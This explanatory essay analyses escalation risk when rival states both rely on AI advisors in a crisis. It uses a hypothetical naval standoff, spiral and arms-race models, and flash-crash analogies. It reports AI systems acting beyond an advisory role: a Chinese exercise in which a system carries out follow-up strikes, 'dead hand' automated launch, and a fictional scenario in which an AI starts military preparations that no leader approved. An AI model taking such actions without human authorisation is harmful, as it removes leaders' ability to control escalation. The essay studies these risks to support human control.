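# Rival States Relying on AI Advisors in the Same Crisis

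## What does it mean for both sides in a crisis to have AI advisors?

In an international crisis, leaders rely on intelligence officers to report what the rival's forces are doing, diplomats and analysts to judge what the rival wants, and military staffs to draw up options. Governments have begun to give parts of this work to AI systems. An AI advisor is an AI system that assesses a situation or recommends actions to the people who decide, but does not act itself. If only one side has an AI advisor, the quality of its advice matters most. If both sides have one, they also have coupled decision loops, meaning that each side's advice influences its actions, which the other side's advisor must then interpret.

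### A standoff at sea

In a hypothetical case, States A and B both claim a shoal in the strait between them. A keeps one destroyer at the shoal. B has two frigates nearby and six truck-mounted missile launchers on its coast, which are normally kept in garages at their base.

A's leader worries that the lone destroyer is vulnerable and sends a second one to join it. B's coastal radar and a satellite pick up the new ship within the hour. They record its type, course and speed, but not A's reason for sending it. B's AI advisor compares the track with A's past deployments and writes a short brief. It estimates a 70 percent chance that A is protecting its first ship and a 30 percent chance that A is preparing to close the shoal to B's vessels. It then ranks three options. The first is to drive the launchers out of their garages into the hills, where they would be harder to destroy. The second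 is to send the frigates closer, and the third is to protest and move nothing. B's leader talks to two ministers and takes the first option because it seems easy and threatens nobody.

A's satellites then photograph six empty launcher garages. A state may disperse its launchers because it fears an attack or because it is about to fire them. A's advisor has to weigh these two explanations and rank options for A's leader, whose choice starts the next round.

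Neither leader has acted rashly so far. But A's advisor is now interpreting a dispersal that A's own move helped to cause, and the photographs don't show that it was a response. The two advisors exchange no messages and affect each other only through their leaders' decisions and the movements of ships and launchers.

The brief on the desk of B's leader combines three tasks:

- *Assessing the situation*: which ship has arrived, where it is and what it is doing.
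- *Forecasting the rival*: what A intends, and how A would answer each of B's possible moves.
- *Recommending an action*: which option best serves B, given some ordering of what B wants.

An advisor can do one of these well and another badly. It might identify the destroyer correctly but misjudge A's intentions. Or it might get both right and still rank the options badly, because its designers gave too much weight to protecting the launchers and too little to how the dispersal would look to A.

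Wyatt Hoffman and Heeu Millie Kim of CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, advised in 2023 that militaries use AI for narrow questions and leave problems such as reading an adversary's intent to human judgment. In the standoff, AI could then track the destroyer but not estimate a 30 percent chance of a closure. This separation may be hard to maintain. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* points out that AI systems on US military networks increasingly determine which data count and how options reach commanders. A tool that only assesses can still influence the decision through what it shows commanders first.

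### Advice, autonomous weapons and automated launch

IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* describes how such advice might work in a strike. A target is about to move, so an analyst asks the system for new options that use only the forces already on station. The system returns a plan with a larger bomb and a revised estimate of civilian harm. An officer, a military lawyer and the authorizing commander then weigh the chance of losing the target against the added harm.

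An autonomous weapon removes that last step by selecting and attacking targets without a further human decision. If B had programmed its launchers to fire on any destroyer that crossed a certain line, no leader would review the radar track before a missile launched. Real products can combine advising with attacking. Defense One's *New products show China's quest to automate battle* (2025) describes a Chinese exercise in which a system from the arms maker Norinco did an advisor's work by sending out drones, tracking targets and devising strike plans, then went beyond that role by carrying out follow-up strikes.

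Automated launch is the extreme case. A "dead hand" system would retaliate on its own if a nuclear attack killed a country's leaders. Kritik Bakis' *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* reports that a minority of American experts now discuss building one with AI, although several nuclear-armed states have promised to keep humans in control of nuclear use.

AI advisors can affect nuclear risk even if they have no connection to launch systems. Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, argue this in *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025). They distinguish AI in nuclear command and control, in the vehicles that deliver nuclear weapons, and in non-nuclear military work. The non-nuclear uses matter to nuclear risk because conventional and nuclear forces often share equipment. American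 early-warning satellites detect both kinds of attack, and Russia's Iskander launchers can carry either kind of warhead. If B's six launchers could also carry either kind, the photograph would be much harder for A's advisor to interpret.

### How a crisis gets worse

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict. SIPRI follows the usual practice of classifying escalation by what the escalating side intended.

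Escalation is deliberate when a state intends it. For example, A's leader orders the destroyers to fire on B's frigates, knowing that B will probably fire back.

Escalation is inadvertent when a state chooses an action without expecting it to escalate the conflict, usually because the action crosses a line that matters to the rival. If A jams B's coastal radar just to hide its own ships, and the same radar feeds B's nuclear early-warning network, B may respond as if A had attacked its nuclear deterrent. The dispersal of the launchers, which B's leader thought threatened nobody, is a milder case.

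Accidental escalation comes from a mistake or an unauthorized act. For example, a gun crew on one of the destroyers might misread a setting during a drill and hit a frigate.

Hoffman and Kim describe how AI failures can cause each kind of escalation. Bad information from a poorly trained or insecure system can lead to inadvertent escalation. Offensive operations that use AI, or that interfere with the rival's AI, can cause accidental escalation by setting off cascading failures. Escalation can also be deliberate. If B discovers that someone has tampered with its AI systems when war looks likely, it may doubt that its forces would survive an attack and decide to strike while it still can. For advisors, inadvertent escalation deserves the most attention because it can happen even when every system works as designed and every leader makes a defensible choice.

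Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first out of fear that the other will. When nuclear weapons are involved, analysts usually call this strategic stability. Suppose B expects to have five of its six launchers left if it fires first, but only one if A does. B then has a reason to fire as soon as an attack by A looks likely, even if B wants no war. If B's launchers were in the hills, where four would survive an attack, B would risk much less by waiting and the crisis would be more stable.

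In a security dilemma, steps that one side takes for its own safety make the other side less safe. A's second destroyer protects the first but also doubles the number of A's warships within range of B's coast. Dispersing B's launchers protects them but makes them harder for A to watch. The dispersal can therefore reduce B's incentive to shoot first and still alarm A. Whether it calms or worsens the crisis depends a good deal on how A's advisor explains the launchers' empty garages.

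### What the United States and China are known to use

The United States publishes far more about its systems than China does. The best documented is the Maven Smart System, which grew out of a 2017 project to find objects in drone video and now combines intelligence and operational data on a shared display. Cameron Stanley (2026), the chief AI officer of the Department of War (the renamed Department of Defense), described its use in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, in *Written Statement for the Record*. He told a House subcommittee in May that Maven and a companion data platform had enabled strikes on more than 13,000 targets and cut some targeting timelines from days to seconds. Maven has more than 50,000 users, and Stanley said those who share its display range from deployed operators to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the president. The speed figures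 come from the official who runs the program, speaking to legislators who oversee it, but the scale of use is hard to doubt.

Maven mostly assesses, while Agent Network, a newer system that dates from June 2026, comes closer to recommending. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* announced software agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. Agent Network does not select or strike targets on its own. General-purpose models have also spread. Stanley counted 1.2 million users of GenAI.mil, the department's platform for commercial frontier models.

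The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, issued in June 2026, directs agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to national-security staff "without delay." It applies to the military, the intelligence agencies, and any other agency with a national-security role. It also orders an update of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, so American policy, too, covers advice to staff and autonomy in weapons in separate documents.

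In a 2025 Air Force trial called DASH 3, six company teams and one in-house team built tools to generate courses of action, such as a bomber's route and the tankers and jamming aircraft needed to support it. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account by Deb Henley, reports that the tools took under a minute and that 97 percent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans met that standard.

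Those numbers should be discounted somewhat. Richards and Arrington (2026), in *The Machine Staff*, note that the 97 percent came from a single vendor, which had cleaned and translated the data before its software worked on the problem, and that the exercise was a two-week sprint. The comparison is also between the best machine result and typical human results. One operator described some of the outputs as roughly 80 percent solutions, useful as a starting point. The Department of War reported that in an earlier trial in the series, two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, but were only as accurate as people. The gain in speed therefore looks solid, but the gain in quality looks less certain.

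In DASH 3, a plan counted as viable if it could work within constraints such as fuel and the available forces. A plan to move B's launchers into the hills could score perfectly and still frighten A. DASH 3 tested recommending plans, so it provides very little evidence about forecasting what a rival will do.

China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), has shown more open interest in forecasting, though the evidence is less direct. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) draws on more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Some were for systems to predict social unrest and political tensions from news, social media and business data. At least one was for a system to help commanders plan responses to major international events, and several were for software to track ships by combining data from many sensors.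 The requests cover all three tasks of an advisor. PLA leaders also have a known motive for wanting such systems, because they distrust their own officers' decision-making skills. However, the requests show only what the PLA wanted. Probasco and colleagues could not tell which projects produced working systems, and the small budgets and short deadlines suggest that many were prototypes.

Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found that Chinese defense companies have won contracts to build AI tools for the armed forces. Recorded Future (2025), a threat-intelligence company, judged that the PLA had "likely procured" generative AI for intelligence work. The South China Morning Post relayed a state television report of a first operational use of AI-assisted decision-making at a naval base, though only to reduce the magnetic field of warships.

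Chinese performance claims deserve more caution than the American ones. According to The Decoder, researchers at Xi'an Technological University say their system, built on the Chinese model DeepSeek, can analyze 10,000 combat scenarios in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for human planners. The Defense Post's *China Says AI Outperformed Human Commanders With 90% Accuracy in Simulation* cites a newspaper report that another system made decisions 43 percent faster than experienced commanders in simulated amphibious assaults. English-language coverage of such claims can be badly wrong. Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* argues that an earlier story reported a military AI experiment based on a vague journal paper that described no such experiment.

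All of this concerns military staffs and intelligence analysts, and there is much less public evidence about national leaders and their closest advisors. CSIS's *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into the Next National Security Council* proposed that White House staff use language models to summarize past debates and help prepare menus of options. Keren Yarhi-Milo's *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?* (2026) warns that AI could repeat leaders' own assumptions back to them with the authority of objective analysis. Neither a proposal nor a warning is evidence of use. The closest thing to a documented case is Stanley's remark that Maven's display reaches the president, but the display provides a shared picture of the battlefield, not a recommendation about whether to fight. No public evidence shows an American or Chinese leader choosing a move in a crisis because an AI system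 ranked it first.

Governments may well have gone further in using AI advisors than the public evidence shows. The White House memorandum provides for a classified annex, and China discloses little about how its leaders decide. AI advice can also reach a leader indirectly. If an official drafts an options paper with a chatbot's help, the leader sees only the paper. With more than a million people on one government platform, it would be surprising if this never happened.

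The standoff between A and B therefore describes how staffs already use AI and how leaders may come to use it. The first question it raises is whether the coupled loops amplify a crisis, so that a second destroyer and six empty garages lead, through a series of reasonable replies, to a fight that neither leader wanted. Mishra, Pandey and colleagues (2025), in *Code, Command, and Conflict*, expect that relying too heavily on AI in military decisions would make escalation less predictable and leave less room for diplomacy. The second question is whether similarity between the advisors dampens the crisis. If A's and B's systems were built on related models, A might predict how B's advisor would interpret a second destroyer, and choose a less alarming way to protect the first.

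## How can reasonable advice on each side add up to a spiral?

In a spiral, each side's moves prompt more moves from the other, so the conflict grows without any new outside cause, even if neither side wants a fight. Van Evera's *Three Types of Spirals* describes this as positive feedback.

### How defensive moves alarm a rival

The political scientist Robert Jervis gives the best-known account of this process in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), building on the security dilemma. States have no higher authority to protect them, so they arm for safety, and their rivals assume the worst and arm in turn. Leaders also form fixed images of their own intentions and the rival's, which makes the dilemma harder to escape.

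A state can make this worse by misjudging what its rival believes, as Jervis (1978) explains in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. The state knows its own weapons are for defense and assumes the rival knows this too. If the rival then objects or arms, the state rules out fear as the reason and concludes that the rival must be aggressive. It arms further, and the rival may reason the same way.

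Jervis's example is a Senate hearing on the NATO treaty in 1949. Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed with a senator that only a nation planning aggression had reason to fear the treaty. On that view, a Soviet objection could only be evidence that the Soviet Union was planning aggression.

A's leader could make the same mistake at the shoal. A sent the second destroyer to protect the first. If A's advisor assumes that B understands this, it would see no innocent reason for B to empty its launcher garages. It would then raise its estimate that B is preparing to fire, although B was reacting to the destroyer.

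How an advisor sets out the options can have a similar effect. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about a possible railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If Britain built one and Russia did not, Britain would gain a considerable defensive advantage. If only Russia built one, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, the railways would cancel out and Britain would have wasted some money. The memo therefore favored building. It left out the possibility that neither side would build, and Jervis notes that this strongly biased the analysis. A Russian officer could have written much the same memo, and if both governments had followed the advice, they would have paid for railways that made neither safer.

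An advisor that always explained a rival's moves as fear would be dangerous too. Jervis argues that the British were inclined to see Hitler as a leader with limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of their views about how the First World War began. Their policy would have suited a Germany that wanted to keep the existing order, but Hitler wanted to overturn it, and the policy helped bring disaster.

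### The burglar downstairs

The states Jervis describes usually arm over months or years. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), the economist Thomas Schelling studied a danger that can develop much faster, in which each side may shoot first because it fears the other is about to.

Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, begins with a householder who takes a gun downstairs and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, or that the householder expects *him* to shoot, which would give the householder a reason to fire first. Each further layer of "he thinks that I think" seems to add to the danger.

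Schelling asked whether fears would compound in this way between two sides that calculate. In his main example, peace is worth 1 to each side. A successful surprise attack is worth 0.5 to the attacker and −0.5 to the victim, and a simultaneous attack is worth 0 to both. Neither side has a good reason to start a war, but each has some known chance of attacking anyway, through irrationality or by mistake.

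Suppose A puts that chance at 20 percent for B. Waiting is then worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7 to A, while attacking is worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so A waits. If the chance is 60 percent, waiting is worth 0.1 and attacking 0.2, so A attacks. B can do the same calculation, so it attacks too. Both sides switch from waiting to attacking at 50 percent. Below that, neither adds to the original risk, because each can see that the other has reason to wait. War becomes certain once the chance passes 50 percent, without the two sides' fears gradually feeding each other.

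Two sides can spiral toward violence if fear makes each more likely to attack. Suppose a householder and a burglar are both armed. The householder becomes more likely to fire as he grows more frightened, and the burglar sees this and becomes more frightened himself. Each man's fear then raises the chance that the other will shoot. Groups can behave this way even if every member is calm. In Schelling's example, a body votes on whether to attack, and its members need different amounts of evidence before they vote yes. As the apparent danger rises, more members vote yes, and a majority for war becomes more likely.

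Schelling also found a version of the spiral that doesn't depend on nervousness or voting, and it bears most directly on AI advisors. A warning system can miss a real attack or report one that isn't happening. For a system of given quality, reducing one kind of error increases the other. If A comes to think an attack by B is more likely, it makes sense for A to act on weaker evidence. That raises the chance that A will attack because of a false alarm, which gives B a reason to act on weaker evidence too.

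Each side adjusts sensibly to a real danger, and each adjustment increases that danger. Schelling showed that the process settles only if the product of the two sides' response strengths is less than 1.

Both sides would often be safer if they agreed to make their systems less sensitive. Schelling doubted that they could enforce such an agreement, because sensitivity depends largely on how each side will interpret evidence, not only on equipment a rival can inspect. This problem seems at least as hard with AI advisors. A could show B its radar, but B still wouldn't know how much evidence would lead A's advisor to warn of an attack, or how A's leader would respond.

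### A model of two reactions

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, had already written equations for arms races in which each side reacts to the other's forces. In a simplified form, they are:

x(next) = a·y + g

y(next) = b·x + h

For the standoff, the symbols have these meanings:

- *x* and *y* are the levels of force that A and B have ready near the shoal, with ships and launchers converted into common units.
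- *a* is the number of units A keeps ready for each unit it sees on B's side, and *b* is the same for B's reaction to A.
- *g* and *h* are what A and B would keep there even if the other had nothing.

In each round, each side looks at the other's current level and sets its own for the next round. Richardson's original equations describe change in continuous time and include a separate term for the cost of arms, which slows the buildup. Here a and b stand for each side's reaction after allowing for that cost.

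Suppose A adds one extra unit. B responds with b extra units in the next round, and A responds to those with a·b extra units in the round after that. The product a·b is the loop gain, the factor by which a move is multiplied each time both sides react. If it is 0.64, A's next additions are 0.64, 0.41 and 0.26 units, and the effect dies away. If it is 1.21, they are 1.21, 1.46 and 1.77 units, and they keep growing. At exactly 1, each addition is repeated in full, so levels keep rising as long as g and h are positive.

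If levels settle, x and y stop changing from one round to the next. Putting the second equation into the first then gives x = a(b·x + h) + g, which rearranges to:

x = (a·h + g) / (1 − a·b)

y = (b·g + h) / (1 − a·b)

As a·b approaches 1, each denominator approaches zero and the settling levels become very large. When a·b is above 1, any gap between the current levels and the balance point grows with every pass through the loop, so the levels never settle there.

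The table shows three pairs of states. In each pair g = h = 2, and both sides start with nothing near the shoal.

| Round | Both sides, a = b = 0.8 | Both sides, a = b = 1.1 | A, with a = 0.7 | B, with b = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 4.88 | 6.62 | 5.08 | 6.08 |
| 4 | 5.90 | 9.28 | 6.26 | 8.10 |
| 10 | 8.93 | 31.87 | 12.36 | 16.00 |
| Eventually | 10 | keeps growing | 21.25 | 27.5 |

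When both sides react at 0.8, the loop gain is 0.64 and both settle at 10. When both react at 1.1, the loop gain is 1.21 and the levels rise without limit, even though each side answers ten units with only eleven. In the unequal pair, B more than matches everything A does, but A's weaker reactions keep the loop gain at 0.84, so the levels settle.

It is hard to tell from the early rounds which kind of crisis is under way. After four rounds, B's level in the unequal pair is 8.10, which is closer to the runaway pair's 9.28 than to the calm pair's 5.90. An analyst watching B's launchers could easily mistake a standoff that will level off for one that will keep escalating.

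The terms g and h can also be negative, which represents goodwill. With a = b = 1.1 and g = h = −2, two sides that start at the balance point of 20 stay there. If both start at 21, they climb to 21.1 and then 21.21, and if both start at 19, they fall to 18.9 and then 18.79. In a pair like this, a concession that moves both sides below the balance point can reverse a race, even though neither side has become less reactive.

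Richardson thought that something similar had happened before the First World War. Futility Closet's *The Tipping Point* (2016) quotes his calculation that goodwill between the two opposing alliances would have offset just £194 million of defense spending by the four countries involved. They spent £199 million in 1909, and Richardson dated the arms race from that year. He found the £194 million by extending a straight line through past spending, so the estimate is too rough for the £5 million gap to mean much.

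### Why testing one advisor is not enough

Suppose B's developers test their advisor on a set of past crises and find that it recommends 1.2 units for every unit on A's side. They still don't know whether it is safe to use in a crisis with A, because the tests contain no information about how strongly A reacts to B. Levels settle if A reacts at 0.7, as in the table, but keep growing if A reacts at 0.9, which makes the loop gain 1.08. With b at 1.2, the dividing line is a = 0.83.

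A's developers have the same problem, and they may find it harder to notice. An advisor that reacts at 0.9 always recommends less than the rival has done, so it would look restrained in any test of A's system alone, even though the two sides' advisors are unstable together.

Testing each advisor separately has some use. If both sides react at less than 1, the loop gain must be below 1, so a rule against ever fully matching the rival would prevent a spiral if both followed it. A state can also give itself some margin. If A holds its reaction to 0.5, levels settle as long as B's stays below 2. But A can't easily check what B's advisor recommends, and A may not want to react so weakly if B might be an aggressor.

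Crisis games can have the same limitation as tests of a single advisor. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes 2023 games in which 29 players, each with at least ten years of national-security experience, made decisions for one nuclear-armed state in a crisis with another. Some players knew how much the rival used AI, while others knew only that it had AI of uncertain capability.

In the opening round, uncertainty about the rival's AI made no significant difference to the overall severity of players' responses. In the third round, after the rival had carried out widespread conventional strikes, the uncertain players chose significantly stronger conventional responses. The sample was small, but this suggests that uncertainty about a rival's systems can make a state react more strongly once fighting has begun.

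The games could not show whether a spiral would have followed, because the organizers had scripted the rival to escalate in every round, whatever the players did. The results are therefore evidence about a but not b. Measuring the loop gain requires an experiment in which both sides can respond, such as a simulation with AI models playing both states.

### How AI advice could change each term

An advisor's reading of the rival affects how strongly the leader it advises reacts. Suppose A would answer each unit of B's forces with 0.5 units of its own if it were sure that B was only defending itself, and with 1.5 if it were sure that B was preparing to attack. A weights the two responses by its advisor's estimate of the chance that B is preparing to attack. At 30 percent, A's reaction is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.8. At 60 percent, it is 1.1. Suppose B's leader works the same way.

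When both advisors' estimates are 30 percent, as in the table's calm pair, both sides settle at 10. If only B's advisor shifts toward a worst-case reading and raises its estimate to 60 percent, the loop gain is 0.88 and the standoff roughly triples in size, with A settling at 30 and B at 35. If both advisors move to 60 percent, the levels keep growing without limit.

Such a shift could come from a reasonable design choice. Missing a real attack is usually worse than raising a false alarm, so developers may prefer an advisor that errs toward warning. States facing the same rival have long differed in how readily they see a threat. Jervis notes that after the First World War, France saw Germany as more of a threat than Britain did, kept a larger army and moved quickly against German assertiveness. Two advisors could likewise study the same photographs of empty garages and recommend very different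 responses.

Better intelligence can lower a and b. If A's advisor can tell that B's launchers have dispersed but are not preparing to fire, A has less reason to send a third destroyer. CSIS argues that critics of military AI often overlook this calming effect of information. It adds that wars are rare, so a system trained on past events would probably treat extra surveillance during a crisis as routine rather than a sign of war. The players were less sure, and some worried that the rival's automated warning systems might not distinguish a show of resolve from deliberate escalation.

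More information doesn't always calm a crisis, however. A can't react to a dispersal that its satellites miss, so an advisor that finds more of B's moves without explaining them could raise *a*. Schelling had a related worry about warning systems. If a system improves so that it gives fewer false alarms at the same detection rate, the two sides may in some cases end up with more false alarms, because each chooses settings that use the improvement to detect more.

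The terms g and h depend partly on what an advisor's designers tell it to value. If the designers of B's advisor give heavy weight to protecting the launchers, it may recommend keeping some of them in the hills even when A has no ships nearby, which raises h. A higher h can't make a stable pair unstable, but the loop multiplies the increase. In the calm pair, adding one unit to h eventually raises B's level by 2.8 units and A's by 2.2. In the unequal pair, where the loop gain is 0.84, it raises B's level by 6.25 units and A's by 4.4.

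Faster advice fits more rounds into a day. In the runaway pair with a = b = 1.1, each side reaches 19 units after a week at one round a day, and 268 at four rounds a day. Speed does not change the loop gain in this model, so a stable pair would reach its settling levels sooner. In an unstable pair, faster advice leaves leaders less time to notice and intervene, as automated trading has done in some market crashes.

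### Can leaders reason their way out?

The most obvious objection to the simple model is that states don't follow formulas. Leaders bargain, send signals and offer concessions. A's leader may decide against sending a third destroyer because the other side would respond with more launchers. The model leaves out this kind of foresight, which is the starting point for bargaining theory's explanations of why rivals fight when a deal would leave both better off.

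Richardson accepted the point. Poast (2021), in *To understand international politics, you need to "think about thinking"*, quotes him as describing what people would do "if they did not stop to think," an idea that Jervis took up. According to the encyclopedia entry *Richardson, Lewis Fry*, his equations described the psychology of a mass of people, with opposing pressures averaged out and no insight or foresight, rather than that of an individual with many choices.

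The model therefore can't forecast how a particular crisis will end. Real reactions also change as a crisis unfolds. B may respond calmly to the second destroyer and with alarm to the third, so that b is 0.6 for the second and 1.4 for the third.

The historical record also gives only limited support for using Richardson's model to forecast. Richardson saw a "machine-like quality" in foreign politics before 1914, and Jervis agrees that the theory fits those years well. But Jervis attributes the fit to European leaders' belief that the attacker would have the advantage, which made them react sharply to one another's military budgets. When defense has the advantage, a state can restore its security by adding less than its rival added, and the race levels off. The fit before 1914 is evidence that states can behave as the model describes under certain conditions, but it doesn't show that they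 usually do.

A spiral can develop even when both sides calculate carefully, as they do in Schelling's warning example. Their responses must satisfy the same condition, a product below 1, for the process to settle. At first, each side responds to the other's current setting without predicting how it will change. Schelling then let each side understand the other's warning technology but not see how the other had set it. The same settings were still an equilibrium, and both sides would still have been safer with less sensitive ones. Understanding the problem is not enough to solve it if neither side can confirm that the other has made its warning system less sensitive.

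In this model, leaders who look ahead can prevent a spiral only by reducing at least one side's reaction until the loop gain is below 1, or by changing g and h enough to reverse the direction of the race. A's leader can do some of this alone by refusing to respond to a dispersal that A probably caused. But working that out takes time, and if both sides' advisors deliver options in minutes, a leader who used to have a day to respond to B's move may have only an hour.

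## Could a crisis escalate as fast as a flash crash?

A flash crash is a sudden market collapse and recovery driven largely by automated trading programs reacting to one another. Writers on military AI have borrowed the term to warn of a "flash war," in which military systems react to one another and escalate too fast for people to stop. The comparison draws mainly on a crash in American markets one afternoon in 2010.

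### The crash of May 6, 2010

By mid-afternoon on May 6, worries about Greek government debt had pushed the Dow Jones down about 2.5 percent. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect the shares it held against a further fall. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 stock index.

The company left the selling to a program set to sell 9 percent of the number of contracts traded across the market in the previous minute. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) quotes at length from the joint report by the two American market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, which describes the program as selling "without regard to price or time." An earlier version of the study (Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues, 2011) adds that the company had once made a sale of similar size partly by hand,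 with programs that did consider price, and that the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell.

The early buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within seconds. Sixteen of their accounts made up almost a third of the day's trading but rarely held more than 3,000 contracts in total, so the traders soon wanted to sell what they had bought. According to the trade publication FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, they had built up about 3,300 contracts and sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44. They were now competing with the mutual fund for buyers.

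*Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) describes the resulting loop, in which selling raised trading volume and higher volume made the mutual fund's program sell faster. By 2:45 the high-frequency firms were mostly trading contracts among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half the market's volume, while their combined holdings changed by only about 200. Under the 9 percent rule, that trading alone would make the program sell about 2,400 more contracts in the next minute, although it had added almost no demand.

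| Time in New York | E-mini price | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 2:32:00 | 1,127.75 | The large sale begins |
| 2:45:27 | 1,070.00 | The price starts to fall much faster |
| 2:45:28 | 1,056.00 | The exchange pauses trading |
| 2:45:33 | 1,056.75 | Trading resumes |
| 3:06:00 | 1,123.75 | The price is almost back to its starting level |

An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange triggered the pause because the next trade would have lowered the price by 6.5 points, more than the 6 allowed. For five seconds, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange completed no trades. When the pause began, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts were waiting, less than 1 percent of the number that morning.

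The market recovered because long-term buyers bought more, even though heavy selling continued. Kirilenko and colleagues found that long-term sellers sold a net total of more than 80,000 contracts during the 13-minute decline and more than 110,000 during the 23-minute rebound. Long-term buyers took only about 50,000 during the decline, but more than 110,000 during the rebound.

The cause of the crash is still partly in dispute. *The Problem of Algorithmic Collisions* (Chiodo and Müller, 2025) attributes it in part to a small trader who placed large orders that he meant to cancel. There is better evidence about how it grew. Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse, while trading much as they had on the three previous days. Their programs therefore didn't need to malfunction to make the crash worse.

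### A spiral that took weeks

In 2011 someone in the biologist Michael Eisen's lab went to Amazon to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology. Two sellers were offering new copies, and the cheaper one cost $1,730,045.91. Eisen watched the prices change and worked out why, as he explains in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*. Once a day, one seller set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other then set its own at 1.270589 times that new price.

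Each rule probably made sense to the seller using it. The first seller wanted to be slightly cheaper than the second. Eisen's best guess is that the second seller didn't own a copy and needed enough margin to buy one if an order came in. Together, the rules multiplied the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, each day. That loop gain is above 1, as in the runaway arms race. At that rate, a $135 book would take about 51 days to reach the peak of $23,698,655.93.

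Prices peaked on April 18. The next day the first seller cut its price to $106.23, and the second, still applying its usual multiple, soon dropped to $134.97.

The Amazon loop shows that a runaway process can be slow. Anyone at either company could have stopped it on any day, but for a long time nobody seems to have looked. In the 2010 flash crash, people had almost no time to react in the last seconds before the pause.

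### From automatic weapons to advisors

Defense One's *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War* (2015), published during United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, is an early statement of the flash war idea. It cited the Amazon loop, the 2010 crash and a false Soviet warning of American missiles in 1983, and argued that weapons acting without human decisions could start a war in a similar way. It proposed keeping a person in the process as a "human circuit breaker." The article says the mutual fund's program was instructed to sell as fast as possible, but the program actually tied its sales to market volume. The actual rule is a better warning for designers because it sounds cautious.

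In 2017, the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research used the term "flash war" to describe the shrinking time between decision and action that growing autonomy encourages. Paul Scharre pointed out in Foreign Policy in 2018 that battlefields lack the circuit breakers that stock markets have.

Three American officers, Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), then applied the idea to advisors in *The Machine Beneath*, an article in the military journal PRISM. They imagined a war between the United States and China on May 17, 2024. Each country has an AI system that recommends actions, the American EARS and the Chinese AMAS. Neither system can order lethal action, but China has let AMAS directly start some non-lethal preparations in logistics, cyber operations, satellites and power supply.

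At 4:35 a.m. in the South China Sea, a Vietnamese fishing boat collides with a Chinese vessel, which sinks with secret weapons equipment aboard. An American carrier group enters the area ten minutes later. At 4:47 EARS reports Chinese cyber intrusions, satellite maneuvers and a power surge at weapon sites. By 5:00 American leaders are discussing a response, and at 5:05 AMAS reports increased message traffic between American bases and Washington.

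EARS reports that China may be considering a sudden strike on islands held by American allies, and recommends a stronger posture to deter it. American leaders order a show of force at 5:15. AMAS identifies this as preparation for an attack and recommends a limited preemptive strike, which Chinese leaders approve at 5:20. Seconds later, EARS warns that missiles will hit the Philippines in 73 seconds and recommends a limited nuclear strike. By 6:24, the two sides have ended a limited nuclear exchange that killed millions.

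The scenario is fiction, so it can show that such a sequence is coherent but not how likely it is. It also depends on automated action, not just advice. Some of the activity that EARS flags at 4:47 is China's automated preparation, which no leader had individually approved. If AMAS could only recommend those steps, EARS would have less to report and the Americans might have less reason for a show of force. The 5:05 report is a purer case of coupled decision loops, because the Americans' own discussion of what to do becomes evidence against them.

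In more recent versions of this argument, human approval may not be enough protection. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* argues that commanders with only minutes to respond may defer to AI, so their involvement might delay escalation without preventing it. Chiodo and Müller treat military escalation as one case of a wider problem, in which programs that are safe alone cause harm when they interact. They note that the parties in the military case are at least known and identifiable, unlike the owners of many other interacting programs.

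### How well does the comparison fit?

In the 2010 flash crash, sales followed almost immediately after the decision to sell. In the standoff at the shoal, advice is only one part of each turn. Suppose B takes 20 hours to answer a move by A: 3 to detect it, 6 for the staff to prepare options, 2 for the leader to decide and 9 for the launchers to reach the hills. An advisor that prepared options instantly would cut the turn to 14 hours. The crisis would run about 1.4 times as fast, still far slower than a flash crash.

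Advisors could speed up a crisis much more by reacting to earlier signs. If A's advisor detects B's order to disperse, A can respond before the launchers move. That removes the 9 hours of driving from B's turn, leaving 5 hours, a quarter of the original. The PRISM war is so fast mainly because, until the missiles fly, each side responds to message traffic, satellite maneuvers and other preparations, and spends little time waiting for ships or troops to arrive. Such signs are usually more ambiguous than a finished deployment, so leaders would have less time and weaker evidence.

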